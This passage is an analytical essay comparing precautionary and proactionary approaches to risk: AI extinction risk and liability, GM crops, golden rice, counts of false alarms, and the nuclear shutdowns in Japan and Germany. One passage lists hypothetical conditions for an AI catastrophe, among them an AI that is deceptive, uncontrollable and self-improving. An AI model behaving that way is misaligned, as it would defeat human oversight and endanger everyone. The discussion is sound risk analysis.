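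Wildavsky came close to seeing this himself in his rule of sacrifice, which says that a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. Short points out that backups work only if they don't fail together with the parts they back up, and in complex, tightly linked systems they often do. Taleb and colleagues draw much the same line between local and systemic harm.

### More's ten rules

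The proactionary principle came out of a 2004 conference held by the Extropy Institute, an organization that hoped to use technology to overcome human limits such as aging. The first draft by More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, had seven parts. A later draft by More (2005), also called *The Proactionary Principle*, had ten:

1. Guard the freedom to innovate, and make those who want restrictions prove their case.
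2. Use objective, structured methods to forecast risks.
3. Consider every reasonable alternative, including doing nothing, and count lost opportunities.
4. Listen to everyone who might be affected.
5. Keep the method as simple as possible.
6. Put human life before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, proven threats before hypothetical ones, and irreversible effects before temporary ones.
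7. Restrict an activity only if the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe, and keep the restriction in proportion.
8. Let people make their own trade-offs where feasible.
9. Treat natural and technological risks alike.
10. Set a date to look at the decision again.

Most supporters of precaution could accept at least half of this list. The disagreement is mainly about rules 1, 6 and 7. When a technology does both good and harm, the July draft, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), recommends repairing the damage and compensating the victims instead of prohibiting the technology. Under the common law, which More prefers, someone who causes an injury is liable in proportion to how foreseeable it was.

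The sociologist Steve Fuller turned More's principle into a political program in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), written with Veronika Lipinska. They want society to encourage risk-taking, and they accept many harms in return for large benefits to the survivors. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller says he doesn't think scale or location explains the difference between precaution and his own view. He admits that the hopeful psychology he describes lay behind the recent financial crash, but thinks a version of it has vindicated the proactionary principle over a longer period. Taleb and colleagues use the same crash as an example of systemic harm. Economies recover from crashes, so Fuller may be right about that one. But his argument relies on benefits that appear over a longer period, and ruin would prevent them.

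### Innovation by default

Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) is mostly about things like drones, driverless cars and home rentals. He argues that if a government plans for every worst case, the best case will never come about, because people discover a technology's benefits by using it. They also adapt to it, often in ways no regulator would have thought of. He would rather rely on education, social pressure and existing law than on permits.

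He doesn't claim that this settles every case. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he grants that precaution is not always as rigid as its critics suggest, and that neither side has a widely shared definition of technological harm. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) applies the same default to AI and cites J. Storrs Hall, who blames regulation for stopping American companies from learning by experience in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

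### When nobody is left to learn or pay

Thierer, Wildavsky and More all rely on roughly the same process. Somebody tries something new and it hurts people. The victims are compensated or the damage is repaired, everyone else sees what went wrong, and the next version is better. Aircraft became safe this way, and the process works even if nobody foresees the fault. But it requires that people can recover and try again, which they can't do after ruin.

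The threat of having to pay compensation is too weak to deter a company from risking human extinction. Suppose a company's product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, 8 billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss is $80 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion can't pay more than $1 trillion, and no insurer could cover the rest, which is about 700 years of the world's output. No court would survive to order payment, but even if one did and took everything the company had, the expected payment would be only $1 million, far too little to make the company careful.

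Trial and error can still help if small accidents come before a large one and have the same cause. Engineers can learn something about meltdowns from a leaking reactor, and a court can punish a near miss by ordering payment to people who are still alive to collect it. But if an atomic bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, there might have been no smaller version of that accident to learn from. Short adds that scientists discover many hazards through research and careful monitoring, without needing an accident.

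Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, puts this objection directly to More. He accepts that people should be free to make local mistakes and learn from them, but wants a different approach where failure could be global. More replied in the comments that he favors some caution. He would hold the makers and users of AI to account through liability, product recalls and insurance. He distrusts a central AI agency because regulators respond to their own incentives and often end up serving the industries they regulate. That is a serious objection to agencies, but it leaves open how liability could work after extinction.

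They also disagreed about how to estimate the danger. More had quoted a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that the AI is agentic, deceptive, uncontrollable and able to improve itself. If each has an independent 50% chance, the chance of all eight is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. But the conditions are probably correlated. If the first has a 50% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance given those before it, the chance of all eight is about 24%. Wood objected that there are several routes to catastrophe, so each adds to the total probability. Four independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a total of about 19%.

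More replied that he too had been uneasy about multiplying the probabilities, and had ended up using his list only as a list of obstacles to disaster. He agreed that adding makes sense for AI risks in general, but still thought his approach mostly right for the scenario in which AI kills everyone. The choice between multiplying and adding matters for his principle because rule 7 allows restrictions only when the probability is significant.

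### Do their exceptions cover ruin?

More's principle has no separate rule for extinction. Rule 6 gives priority to threats to human life and irreversible effects, which would put extinction near the top, but most new dangers would still rank low because the rule also favors addressing immediate, proven and more certain threats. More also says to prefer the measure with the highest expected value. That clause could justify quite strict precautions for someone who counts extinction as an enormous loss, but rule 7 allows restrictions only once the danger is already fairly probable.

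Thierer goes further and accepts that "a light version of the precautionary principle" may be needed against harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He calls this an anti-catastrophe principle, as Sunstein had. In a table in his book, he adds that the harm should be highly probable. This is a strange condition for a precautionary rule, because hardly anyone needs a special principle to justify stopping a disaster that is highly probable and about to happen.

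His examples don't fit his conditions either. He says governments rightly restrict the possession of uranium and bazookas. But a bazooka can't do irreversible damage to a whole society, and most people who owned one would probably never fire it at anyone. In practice he seems to use a looser test, under which a small chance of something bad enough justifies restriction. He also wants more prudence about genetic engineering and cloning because they could change what it means to be human.

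| | Taleb and colleagues | More | Thierer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the burden of proof?** | The innovator, if ruin is possible | Whoever wants a restriction | Whoever wants a restriction |
| **How likely must the disaster be?** | Any genuine chance | Significantly probable | Highly probable |
| **Do distant dangers count?** | Fully | Less than immediate ones | Generally not |
| **Can benefits outweigh the danger?** | No | Yes | Yes |

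Neither exception is a precaution specifically against ruin. A one-in-10,000 chance of extinction in 30 years would fail Thierer's stated test on both probability and timing, and More's at least on probability.

Wildavsky's position is closer to precaution against ruin. In his 1979 letter, he wanted people to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. He favored a mixture of energy sources so that no single failure could do too much damage, and he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry. Taleb and colleagues similarly accept nuclear energy in small amounts but not in large ones.

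Wildavsky rejected adding caution at the end of a risk assessment. An assessor who uses expected values has already counted how bad each outcome is, so deciding to "be conservative" afterward counts it again. This is a good objection if extinction is a finite loss and the assessor has given it its full weight. It is weaker when the probability is a guess, and he thought prediction was least reliable in those cases.

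### Does barring ruin allow more risk?

In *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, Taleb and his co-authors reply to the charge that they oppose progress. They say their version of the precautionary principle exists "precisely to allow a broader class of risk". They argue that their critics confuse the claim that most improvements come from new technology with the claim that all new technology is an improvement. They say fewer than 0.1% of new technologies succeed, but give no source for the figure.

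If so many inventions fail, society needs a great many trials to find the good ones, and it can keep running them only if each failure does little damage. Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If she stakes everything on each toss, her expected wealth after 20 tosses is about $38,000, but her chance of having any money left is only 1 in 27,000. If she instead stakes a fifth of her money each time, a typical run of 12 heads and 8 tails leaves her with about $1,500, and she can go on playing.

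This makes it plausible that a rule against ruin could be combined with more freedom elsewhere. But the 2014 paper leaves other risks to ordinary regulation, which may be strict, and Read wants a policy that slows technology considerably. To allow the broader class of risks, someone would have to combine Taleb's prohibition with Thierer's default, letting people try anything that can't cause ruin.

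The two rules fit together well enough except when nobody knows how to classify a new technology. Thierer would allow it until somebody shows that it is dangerous, while Taleb and colleagues would stop it until somebody shows that its effects stay local. The dispute over a company's new AI system is about which of these defaults to apply, and combining the rules doesn't settle it.

### Two kinds of acceleration

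In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an extreme version of the case against precaution. He listed the precautionary principle and "existential risk" among the ideas he opposed. He wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented were a form of murder. More's rules at least require comparing the dangers on each side, but Andreessen's argument doesn't obviously account for the danger that AI itself could kill people.

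Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered a month later with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He is also enthusiastic about most technology, but he thinks AI could cause human extinction. He proposes "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. This keeps the decentralized experiments that Wildavsky liked and directs them toward making systems harder to destroy.

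This approach works only where defense can keep up. According to *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of a panel that included More, the futurist Anders Sandberg distinguished computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers can more or less hold in check, from nuclear weapons, which need control from above. He thought AI might be somewhere in between. More warned there that preventing AI everywhere would take a global authoritarian regime, which he considers an existential threat to freedom. Buterin shares some of that fear, but in 2025 he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's supply of large-scale computing power by 90% or more for a year or two if a disaster seemed close. Under Thierer's stated conditions, such a cut would be justified only if the disaster were highly probable by then.

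### American policy

Hostility to precaution was common among officials before the current boom. Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* describes a white paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, who found this hostility taking hold at high levels of AI policymaking in the United States and Britain, where some people treated precaution as little better than Luddism.

The US federal government moved further toward innovation by default in 2025. In January, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety and replaced it with one about removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

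One likely target was California, which had passed a law that September requiring the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Developers can still experiment without permission and don't have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, so the law is much closer to Thierer's approach than to Taleb's. But it gives outsiders a better chance of hearing about a small failure before a large one happens.

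Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. This probably makes another attempt to override state laws harder, though almost every Republican senator also voted against the ban in 2025. A stricter federal law would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

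## What does the record of genetically modified crops show?

Farmers have grown genetically modified crops on a large scale for thirty years. In a 2014 paper mainly about this technology, Taleb and colleagues argued that the crops could cause global ruin because they spread, cannot be recalled, and bypass natural selection. Taleb and colleagues also think monoculture increases the risk. Farmers grow the same crop over huge areas, so a weakness in one field is likely to be in all of them, and a seed company can multiply a new plant until it makes up a large share of its species.

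Taleb and his co-authors specify on their project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, that they mean transgenic crops, which carry genes transferred from another organism. They consider these a different class of risk from conventionally bred plants.

### Thirty years of planting

Farmers planted 4.2 million acres of genetically modified crops in 1996 and about 450 million in 2014, according to an essay by the science journalist Ronald Bailey (2016) attacking Taleb's position. The total is now around 500 million acres, roughly the area of Mexico. Most of the plants tolerate a weedkiller, produce a protein that kills insects, or both. Those that produce the protein are called Bt crops, after *Bacillus thuringiensis*, the soil bacterium it comes from.

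The US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that food from modified crops was riskier to eat than food from conventional ones. They also compared disease rates in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten modified food since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten very little. The comparison did not suggest that the crops had increased rates of cancer, obesity, autism or food allergies. They also found no conclusive evidence that the crops had damaged the environment, but warned that long-term environmental changes are hard to trace to one cause.

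Farmers seem to have gained a good deal. Bailey cites a 2014 analysis of 147 studies, in which the crops reduced chemical pesticide use by 37% on average and raised yields by 22% and profits by 68%. But the National Academies saw no sign that modified crops had made American yields grow faster than before. Both findings can be true, because a Bt gene mostly saves plants that insects would have eaten, which helps most where farmers had few other ways to kill the insects.

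The average for pesticides also combines different results for the two traits. In a 2016 study of American farm records by Edward Perry and colleagues, farmers who grew Bt corn used about 11% less insecticide than those who didn't, but farmers who grew herbicide-tolerant soybeans used 28% more herbicide.

Genetically modified crops have caused problems. Spraying the same weedkiller every year favors any weed that survives it, and Palmer amaranth, a pigweed that can grow taller than a person, now resists glyphosate across much of the American South. Insects have also evolved resistance to Bt crops. Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues counted three cases by 2005, and 26 by 2020, in which resistance had made a Bt crop less effective. In the 2000s, creeping bentgrass, a lawn grass modified to tolerate weedkiller, escaped from test fields in Oregon and Idaho, and nobody has managed to get rid of it.

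Taleb and colleagues worry about these kinds of problems on a much larger scale. Farmers lost money and went back to older chemicals or to pulling weeds by hand.

### Can the crops run wild?

The philosopher Giovanni Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, argues that "GMO" is not a meaningful category. It covers plants with many different traits, made in different ways, and leaves out others that are nearly the same as plants it includes. For example, farmers can buy corn that engineers made tolerant of one weedkiller by inserting a gene, and corn that breeders made tolerant of another by causing random mutations in its DNA. Taleb and colleagues would restrict only the corn with the inserted gene.

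Breeders have used radiation and chemicals to create mutations for nearly a century. Bailey counts more than 3,200 officially released varieties, over 1,000 of them staple crops, and says that if these are safe, the smaller and more precise changes made by genetic engineering can hardly threaten the planet. Taleb and colleagues wouldn't accept the safety record of these varieties as evidence, because it is no longer than a century. But they still need a reason to treat the two methods differently. Mutation breeding is also fast, and seed companies can multiply its products just as quickly, so someone who took the argument about bypassing selection seriously would restrict both methods.

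Bailey's best point is that modified crops are unlikely to spread in the wild, because farmers have bred crops for high yields and easy harvesting, which makes them bad at surviving on their own. Corn, for example, can't scatter its seeds without help. He accepts that modified crops pass genes to wild relatives, and that this can produce hardier weeds or occasionally wipe out a rare plant. Conventional crops do the same, and he thinks these effects are nothing like global ecocide.

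The argument that crops can't survive in the wild is convincing for corn and soybeans but not for every modified plant. Tagliabue writes that no modified plant could spread uncontrollably across the planet, which is probably true, but the bentgrass did spread beyond anyone's control in part of Oregon. In a longer essay for the Genetic Literacy Project, *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category*, he also mentions the American chestnut, which an imported fungus almost wiped out. Researchers have engineered a tree to resist the fungus, and he finds it absurd to consider replanting it a threat to the planet. He may be right, but the tree is meant to live and breed in wild forests, so that argument doesn't apply, and anyone who wants to show that the tree is safe has to discuss what the added gene does.

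Bailey responds to the worry about monoculture by pointing out that American seed catalogs listed more than 7,000 varieties of corn in 2010, but thousands of varieties can share one weakness. In 1970 most American corn had inherited the same trait from conventional breeding, and a fungus that attacked plants with this trait destroyed about 15% of the national crop. Seed companies soon went back to corn without the trait. The episode supports the worry about monoculture, although it did not involve genetic engineering and the country recovered quickly.

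Tagliabue also answers part of the argument about health by saying that corn syrup, oil and starch are exactly the same whether or not the corn was modified. If so, modification can't harm people's health through these ingredients, which would reach the most people. People who eat a whole Bt vegetable do swallow the new protein, so somebody has to test it. Bailey says the Food and Drug Administration won't approve a new crop until it is satisfied that the food is safe, but the agency's safety consultation is voluntary. Taleb and colleagues therefore have some reason to complain about weak oversight, though companies routinely go through the consultation.

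The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014), calls the argument made by Taleb and his coauthors mathematically rigorous but biologically naive. He thinks ecosystems usually absorb a shock and settle into a new balance, even after an invasive species does terrible damage. He borrows their idea that harm grows faster than the size of a shock. Someone who falls one foot a hundred times will probably be fine, while a single fall of a hundred feet may be fatal. Novella thinks introducing a modified crop is like a one-foot fall.

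Taleb and colleagues agree that the harm from very small shocks doesn't accumulate. In their example, a coffee cup survives countless tiny earthquakes but breaks in a large one. They therefore disagree with Novella about how large a shock a modified crop is, which only biological evidence can settle.

### Potatoes and carpenters

Taleb and colleagues answer appeals to biology with their comparison to the carpenter who builds roulette wheels. They add that geneticists don't know all the medical and environmental effects of changing a gene and aren't trained in how such ignorance affects risk.

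That is a fair reply to anyone who relies on credentials, but Tagliabue, Novella and Bailey, who aren't geneticists either, argue from facts about plants. We can use probability theory to work out what happens if people keep taking a small chance of ruin, but not whether corn can invade a forest.

Tagliabue overreaches when he accuses Taleb and colleagues of a blunder for writing about plants' resistance to "herbicides or pesticides". The wording is loose, because herbicides are a kind of pesticide, but it doesn't show ignorance, and the argument about ruin doesn't depend on it.

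Taleb and colleagues' reply about potatoes is weaker. They say farmers had developed the plants gradually before anyone took them to Europe, but Andean farmers adapted the potato to the Andes, not to Ireland. Their reasoning about animal viruses that jump to people should also make them worry about a plant that evolved on a different continent.

They also use the nineteenth-century potato famine to illustrate the danger of monoculture. About a million people died in Ireland after a disease destroyed the crop. So the potato, which they present as safely tested, contributed to one of the worst disasters in the history of farming. That disaster involved no genetic engineering and came nowhere near ending humanity.

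### What did the delay of golden rice cost?

Researchers in Switzerland and Germany announced golden rice in 2000. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and make infections deadlier. Bailey cites an estimate of 1.9 to 2.8 million preventable deaths a year, but that seems far too high now. A 2015 study in *The Lancet Global Health* attributed about 106,000 children's deaths in 2013 to the deficiency.

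The best-known estimate of the harm from the delay comes from the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman, who in 2014 asked why India had not approved the rice. In their model, a government can approve it now or wait for more information. Because approval may be hard to reverse, a sensible government waits until the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. They calculated that for waiting to make sense, the costs must have seemed to be at least $199 million a year. They also calculated that Indians had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade without the rice. If young children who died lost about 60 years each, that is roughly 23,000 deaths.

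People often attribute the second figure to opposition to modified crops. That is right only if the rice was ready soon after 2000, farmers would have planted it, and the people who needed it would have eaten it. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied rice farming in the Philippines, dispute that it was ready. The original rice contained little beta-carotene, and breeders struggled for years to make later versions yield as much as the varieties farmers already grew. Supporters of the rice answer that strict rules also slowed the breeding, since researchers needed permission for every outdoor trial. Both explanations are probably partly right, so the 1.4 million years of life are better read as the loss from not having the rice than as the loss from precaution.

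Taleb and colleagues question the motives of the companies that promote golden rice, and object to a trial that fed it to Chinese children without proper consent. Tagliabue replies that these complaints have nothing to do with ruin, and this is right, because a trial can be unethical even if the rice is harmless.

### Courts and lawmakers

The Philippines has gone furthest in using precaution against these crops. According to a case summary on InforMEA, an environmental law database, environmental groups sued over field trials of a Bt eggplant, and lower courts applied the precautionary principle and issued a writ of kalikasan, which protects the right to a healthy environment. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in December 2015. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk*, an essay on Rupert Read's website, calls the ruling a landmark and says its defenders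 used the argument from ruin. But the Supreme Court set the decision aside in July 2016 because the trials were over and the case was moot.

The government next approved golden rice for commercial growing, in July 2021, according to PhilRice, the state institute that developed the local version. The Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* reports that the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for golden rice and Bt eggplant in April 2024, citing the constitutional right to health. The Court of Appeals narrowed its ruling that August but kept the ban on growing the two crops commercially. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to the Manila Bulletin (2025). There seems to have been no decision since.

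The appeals court acted because there was no "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, the Inquirer reports, so its reasoning was not specific to ruin. The essay on Read's website criticizes that phrase because nobody ever has full certainty, so the principle would always seem to apply. The court also left other modified crops alone. Filipino farmers have grown modified corn for about two decades, according to ISAAA (2026), an organization that promotes such crops. If transgenic plants threatened the whole planet, it would make little sense to stop only the rice.

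In 2018, the European Union's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the strict law on modified organisms, even if they contain no foreign DNA. A new regulation loosens the rules for plants made by targeted mutation or by adding genes from plants that breeders could have crossed with them. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028.

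The regulation puts these plants into two categories and leaves transgenic crops under the old law. Regulators will treat a plant like a conventional one once they have checked that it has only a few changes, of a kind that could have come from conventional breeding. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment and an authorization. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can't get the easier treatment.

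This is partly a victory for Tagliabue, who wants regulators to judge the plant rather than the method. But Europe still treats transgenic plants as a separate class, as Taleb and colleagues do. Their reasons would support stricter rules than Europe's, because an edited plant also skips generations of natural selection, and a company can spread it around the world as fast as a transgenic one.

### What can people infer from thirty years without disaster?

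Suppose modified crops carry the same chance of ruin, *p*, every year, and that the years are independent. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record of *n* years, statisticians often set the chance of such a record at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For a small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 years, the upper bound is 3/30, or about 10% a year. The clean record therefore rules out only risks above that level, which is far higher than anyone thinks the danger is.

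| Yearly risk of ruin | Chance of 30 years without ruin |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% |

The record of genetically modified crops does little to refute a 1% yearly risk of ruin. Someone who initially thought the crops were equally likely to be harmless or to carry that risk should now put the chance that they carry it at about 43%.

Bailey says people and livestock have eaten trillions of servings of modified food without any harm that scientists can detect. Counting each serving as a separate test makes *n* enormous but adds no information about ruin, because it only divides the same thirty years into smaller pieces. Suppose the total is 3 trillion servings over 30 years. The bound on the risk per serving is then one in a trillion, but people eat 100 billion servings a year, so the bound on the yearly risk is again about 10%. The servings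 are good evidence against a different danger, a poison that makes individual people ill soon after they eat it.

The absence of medium-sized disasters is more informative. If harm from the crops followed a typical fat-tailed pattern, in which events ten times as bad are about ten times as rare, many regional disasters would probably occur before a global one. Thirty years without a regional collapse would then put the yearly risk of something a thousand times worse at no more than about one in 10,000. Taleb and colleagues could answer with their example of a coffee cup, which shows no damage until an earthquake breaks it. The inference works only if large and small harms have the same kind of cause.

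Most of the reassurance therefore has to come from knowing how the plants work. People know that corn dies out without farmers, that refined oil is the same from modified and unmodified plants, and what the Bt protein does inside an insect. This knowledge can justify an estimate far below 10% a year, and research can improve it, whereas the bound improves only with time. The knowledge has to be specific to each crop, since what is true of corn was not true of bentgrass.

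### The crops and the principle

Judged this way, the claim that modified crops threaten global ruin looks weak. Taleb and colleagues show that the crops are widespread and that some of their genes can't be recalled, but they don't describe how a gene for weedkiller tolerance could end humanity or the living world. The problems that have appeared are ordinary farming problems, which the crops have sometimes made worse. Their better points, about monoculture and weak testing, support more varied planting and stricter trials for conventional crops as well as modified ones.

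None of this refutes the rule against risking ruin, which could be sound even if it has been misapplied to crops. Novella rejects the rule's application to genetically modified crops but accepts that people should tolerate essentially no risk of destroying civilization, except in extreme cases such as a one-in-a-trillion chance in exchange for nearly limitless clean energy.

Taleb and colleagues decide where the precautionary rule applies by looking only at how a system is connected, and the record of genetically modified crops does count against that approach. Connections show how far a harm could spread, but not whether any fatal harm exists. If wide reach were enough, the rule would cover every staple food.

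Biologists have since made a similar case for precaution that explains how the harm could happen. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance, and most of the viruses and microbes that control ordinary bacteria couldn't attack them. The group included researchers who had been working toward mirror life. They recommended that nobody create it without compelling evidence that it would be safe, which is very close to what Taleb and colleagues ask for.

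## How often has precaution turned out to be a mistake?

Modified crops are only one case. Defenders of precaution cite many early warnings that governments ignored, such as those about asbestos, while critics cite scares that came to nothing. A few researchers have tried to count both kinds of mistake.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published 14 case histories of hazards on which governments had acted too late. The editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. For the agency's second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched for such examples themselves. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* collects 88 cases that someone had described as overregulation, many of them from Wildavsky and other critics of environmental rules.

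They found four false alarms, counting a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and scientists could later say with at least 67% confidence that the risk wasn't there.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics looked at only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
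| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The United States required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, apparently through a mechanism that doesn't matter in humans. American regulators were also slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. The other two false alarms led the government to take extra action. After the corn blight of 1970, it had farmers plant more corn in case the fungus did as much damage again, but it did less. In 1976, the government tried to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu.

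Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new flu that resembled the deadly strain of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford said he would rather "gamble on the side of caution". About 40 million people got vaccinated against the flu, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. Including lawsuits, the program cost about $225 million.

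Hansen and Tickner doubt that this was a bad decision at the time. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion, so a 6% chance of another like it would have justified the program on financial grounds alone, if the vaccine worked perfectly. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until swine flu reappeared, which would have kept vaccination possible with much less risk. Some officials thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

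### Is four out of 88 a low rate?

Four in 88 isn't an error rate for precaution, because 11 of the cases involved no regulation. Among the 32 cases that the study settled as either real risks or false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. If we add the 32 undecided cases, the share could be anywhere from 6% to 56%. The 88 cases also aren't a fair sample of regulations, since they are the ones critics chose to complain about.

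The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox attacked the criteria when Hansen and his colleagues first published the count. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he argues that they called many uncertain risks real without evidence of actual or potential harm, for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. That could explain why they found so few false alarms.

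The standard of proof is also lopsided. Hansen and Tickner themselves mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category for things that probably don't cause cancer. If scientists almost never declare anything safe, almost no alarm can count as false. The undecided cases included mobile phones, but a review commissioned by the organization concluded in 2024 that they probably don't cause brain cancer.

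The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmentalists, objected on Cambridge Network to the study's undecided verdict on genetically modified crops. It also wrongly accused the study of treating the link between the MMR vaccine and autism as undecided. Hansen and Tickner wrote that the large studies had found no link, and they left the case out because no government had restricted the vaccine.

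I think the more serious problem is that a regulation can be a mistake even when the risk is real. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, although most American forests showed no known harm. We can't tell from this whether the controls were worth their cost. The National Academies point out that sorting substances into dangerous and safe is a useful simplification, but that real problems are usually a matter of degree. The study also excludes cases where a precaution creates a new danger, the cases that worry Sunstein most.

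A different count gives a much higher share of false alarms. The sociologist Allan Mazur looked at 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971, using a list another researcher compiled in the 1970s. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Mazur counted warnings whether or not anyone acted on them, so the two results don't contradict each other. He also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions were more often right than those from government agents or citizens' groups, and that the amount of publicity was unrelated to whether a warning was right.

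### Steel's argument from history

Steel uses the historical record to justify precaution. He finds many "prolonged and ultimately costly delays" in dealing with environmental problems, and few cases where governments rushed into regulation that was both unnecessary and seriously harmful. If officials usually act too late, a rule that pushes them to act sooner should improve their decisions. Boyer-Kassem compares this to a driver who knows she tends to overestimate her skill and so has a reason to be more careful.

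Munthe (2015), in *Precaution, bioethics and normative justification*, replies that Steel hasn't shown that a precautionary rule would have made things better. A government that ignored doctors' warnings about asbestos might have ignored the rule too. Munthe adds that calling the delays errors requires an ethical view about how much risk is acceptable, which Steel tries to do without. This second objection matters for close cases but not for asbestos, which still kills more than 200,000 people a year, because hardly any ethical view would accept that many deaths for the sake of insulation.

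Steel's comparison may also be unfair to the other side. He complains that people who study the side effects of regulation look only for bad ones. Neil Manson replies in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that the fault lies with those people, since their method could also count good side effects.

The victims of too much caution are also harder to find, and finding them usually takes statistics. A doctor can diagnose a lung disease caused by asbestos, but nobody can name the patient who would have lived if a company had developed a drug it abandoned. A historian who collects known disasters will therefore find more that came from too little caution, even if the two kinds of mistake are equally common.

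### Closing reactors in Japan and Germany

After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down all its other reactors within 14 months. Power companies burned more imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose by up to 38% in some regions. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the consequences in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019).

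They used the fact that electricity prices rose most in regions that had relied most on nuclear power. In data from 21 large cities, higher prices led people to use less electricity, and more people died in very cold weather. They estimated 1,280 extra deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities held 28% of the population, so the national total would be about 4,600 if the rest of the country was similar. They concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

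The estimate depends on separating the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the disaster. Another study, by Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka, found that the government's campaigns to save electricity led to more deaths on very hot days, which supports the general idea that using less power can cause deaths. Neither result includes deaths from burning more fossil fuel.

But the comparison with Fukushima is the wrong one for judging the decision, because closing reactors in 2012 couldn't prevent an accident in 2011. It could only prevent later ones. Suppose 50 reactors would have run for four more years, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a serious accident, which is a pessimistic figure. That makes 0.2 expected accidents. To save as many lives as the higher prices cost, the shutdown would have needed to prevent accidents that killed an average of:

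4,600 ÷ 0.2 = 23,000 people

The World Health Organization estimates that Chernobyl will eventually cause up to 9,000 deaths. On these numbers, the long shutdown was a mistake, but a few months of inspections might not have been, because nobody knew in 2011 how many other plants had the same weakness.

Germany closed 10 of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a machine learning model on hourly data from power plants to predict what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and cost about $12 billion a year in total. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the annual cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion,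 still mostly from deaths.

Supporters of the phase-out reply that Germany was building wind and solar power at the same time, and that coal use fell over the decade. The economists' model assumes that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power with the reactors running. If the political bargain to close the reactors helped pay for renewables, the phase-out cost less than the model estimates. But if the reactors had stayed open, the same wind farms could have replaced more coal.

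Neither shutdown would count as a false alarm under Hansen and Tickner's definition, because reactor accidents are a real risk. Both are still evidence against precaution in general, but they are weaker evidence against the version Taleb and colleagues defend, because they leave nuclear energy on a small scale to cost-benefit analysis.

### The coronavirus note

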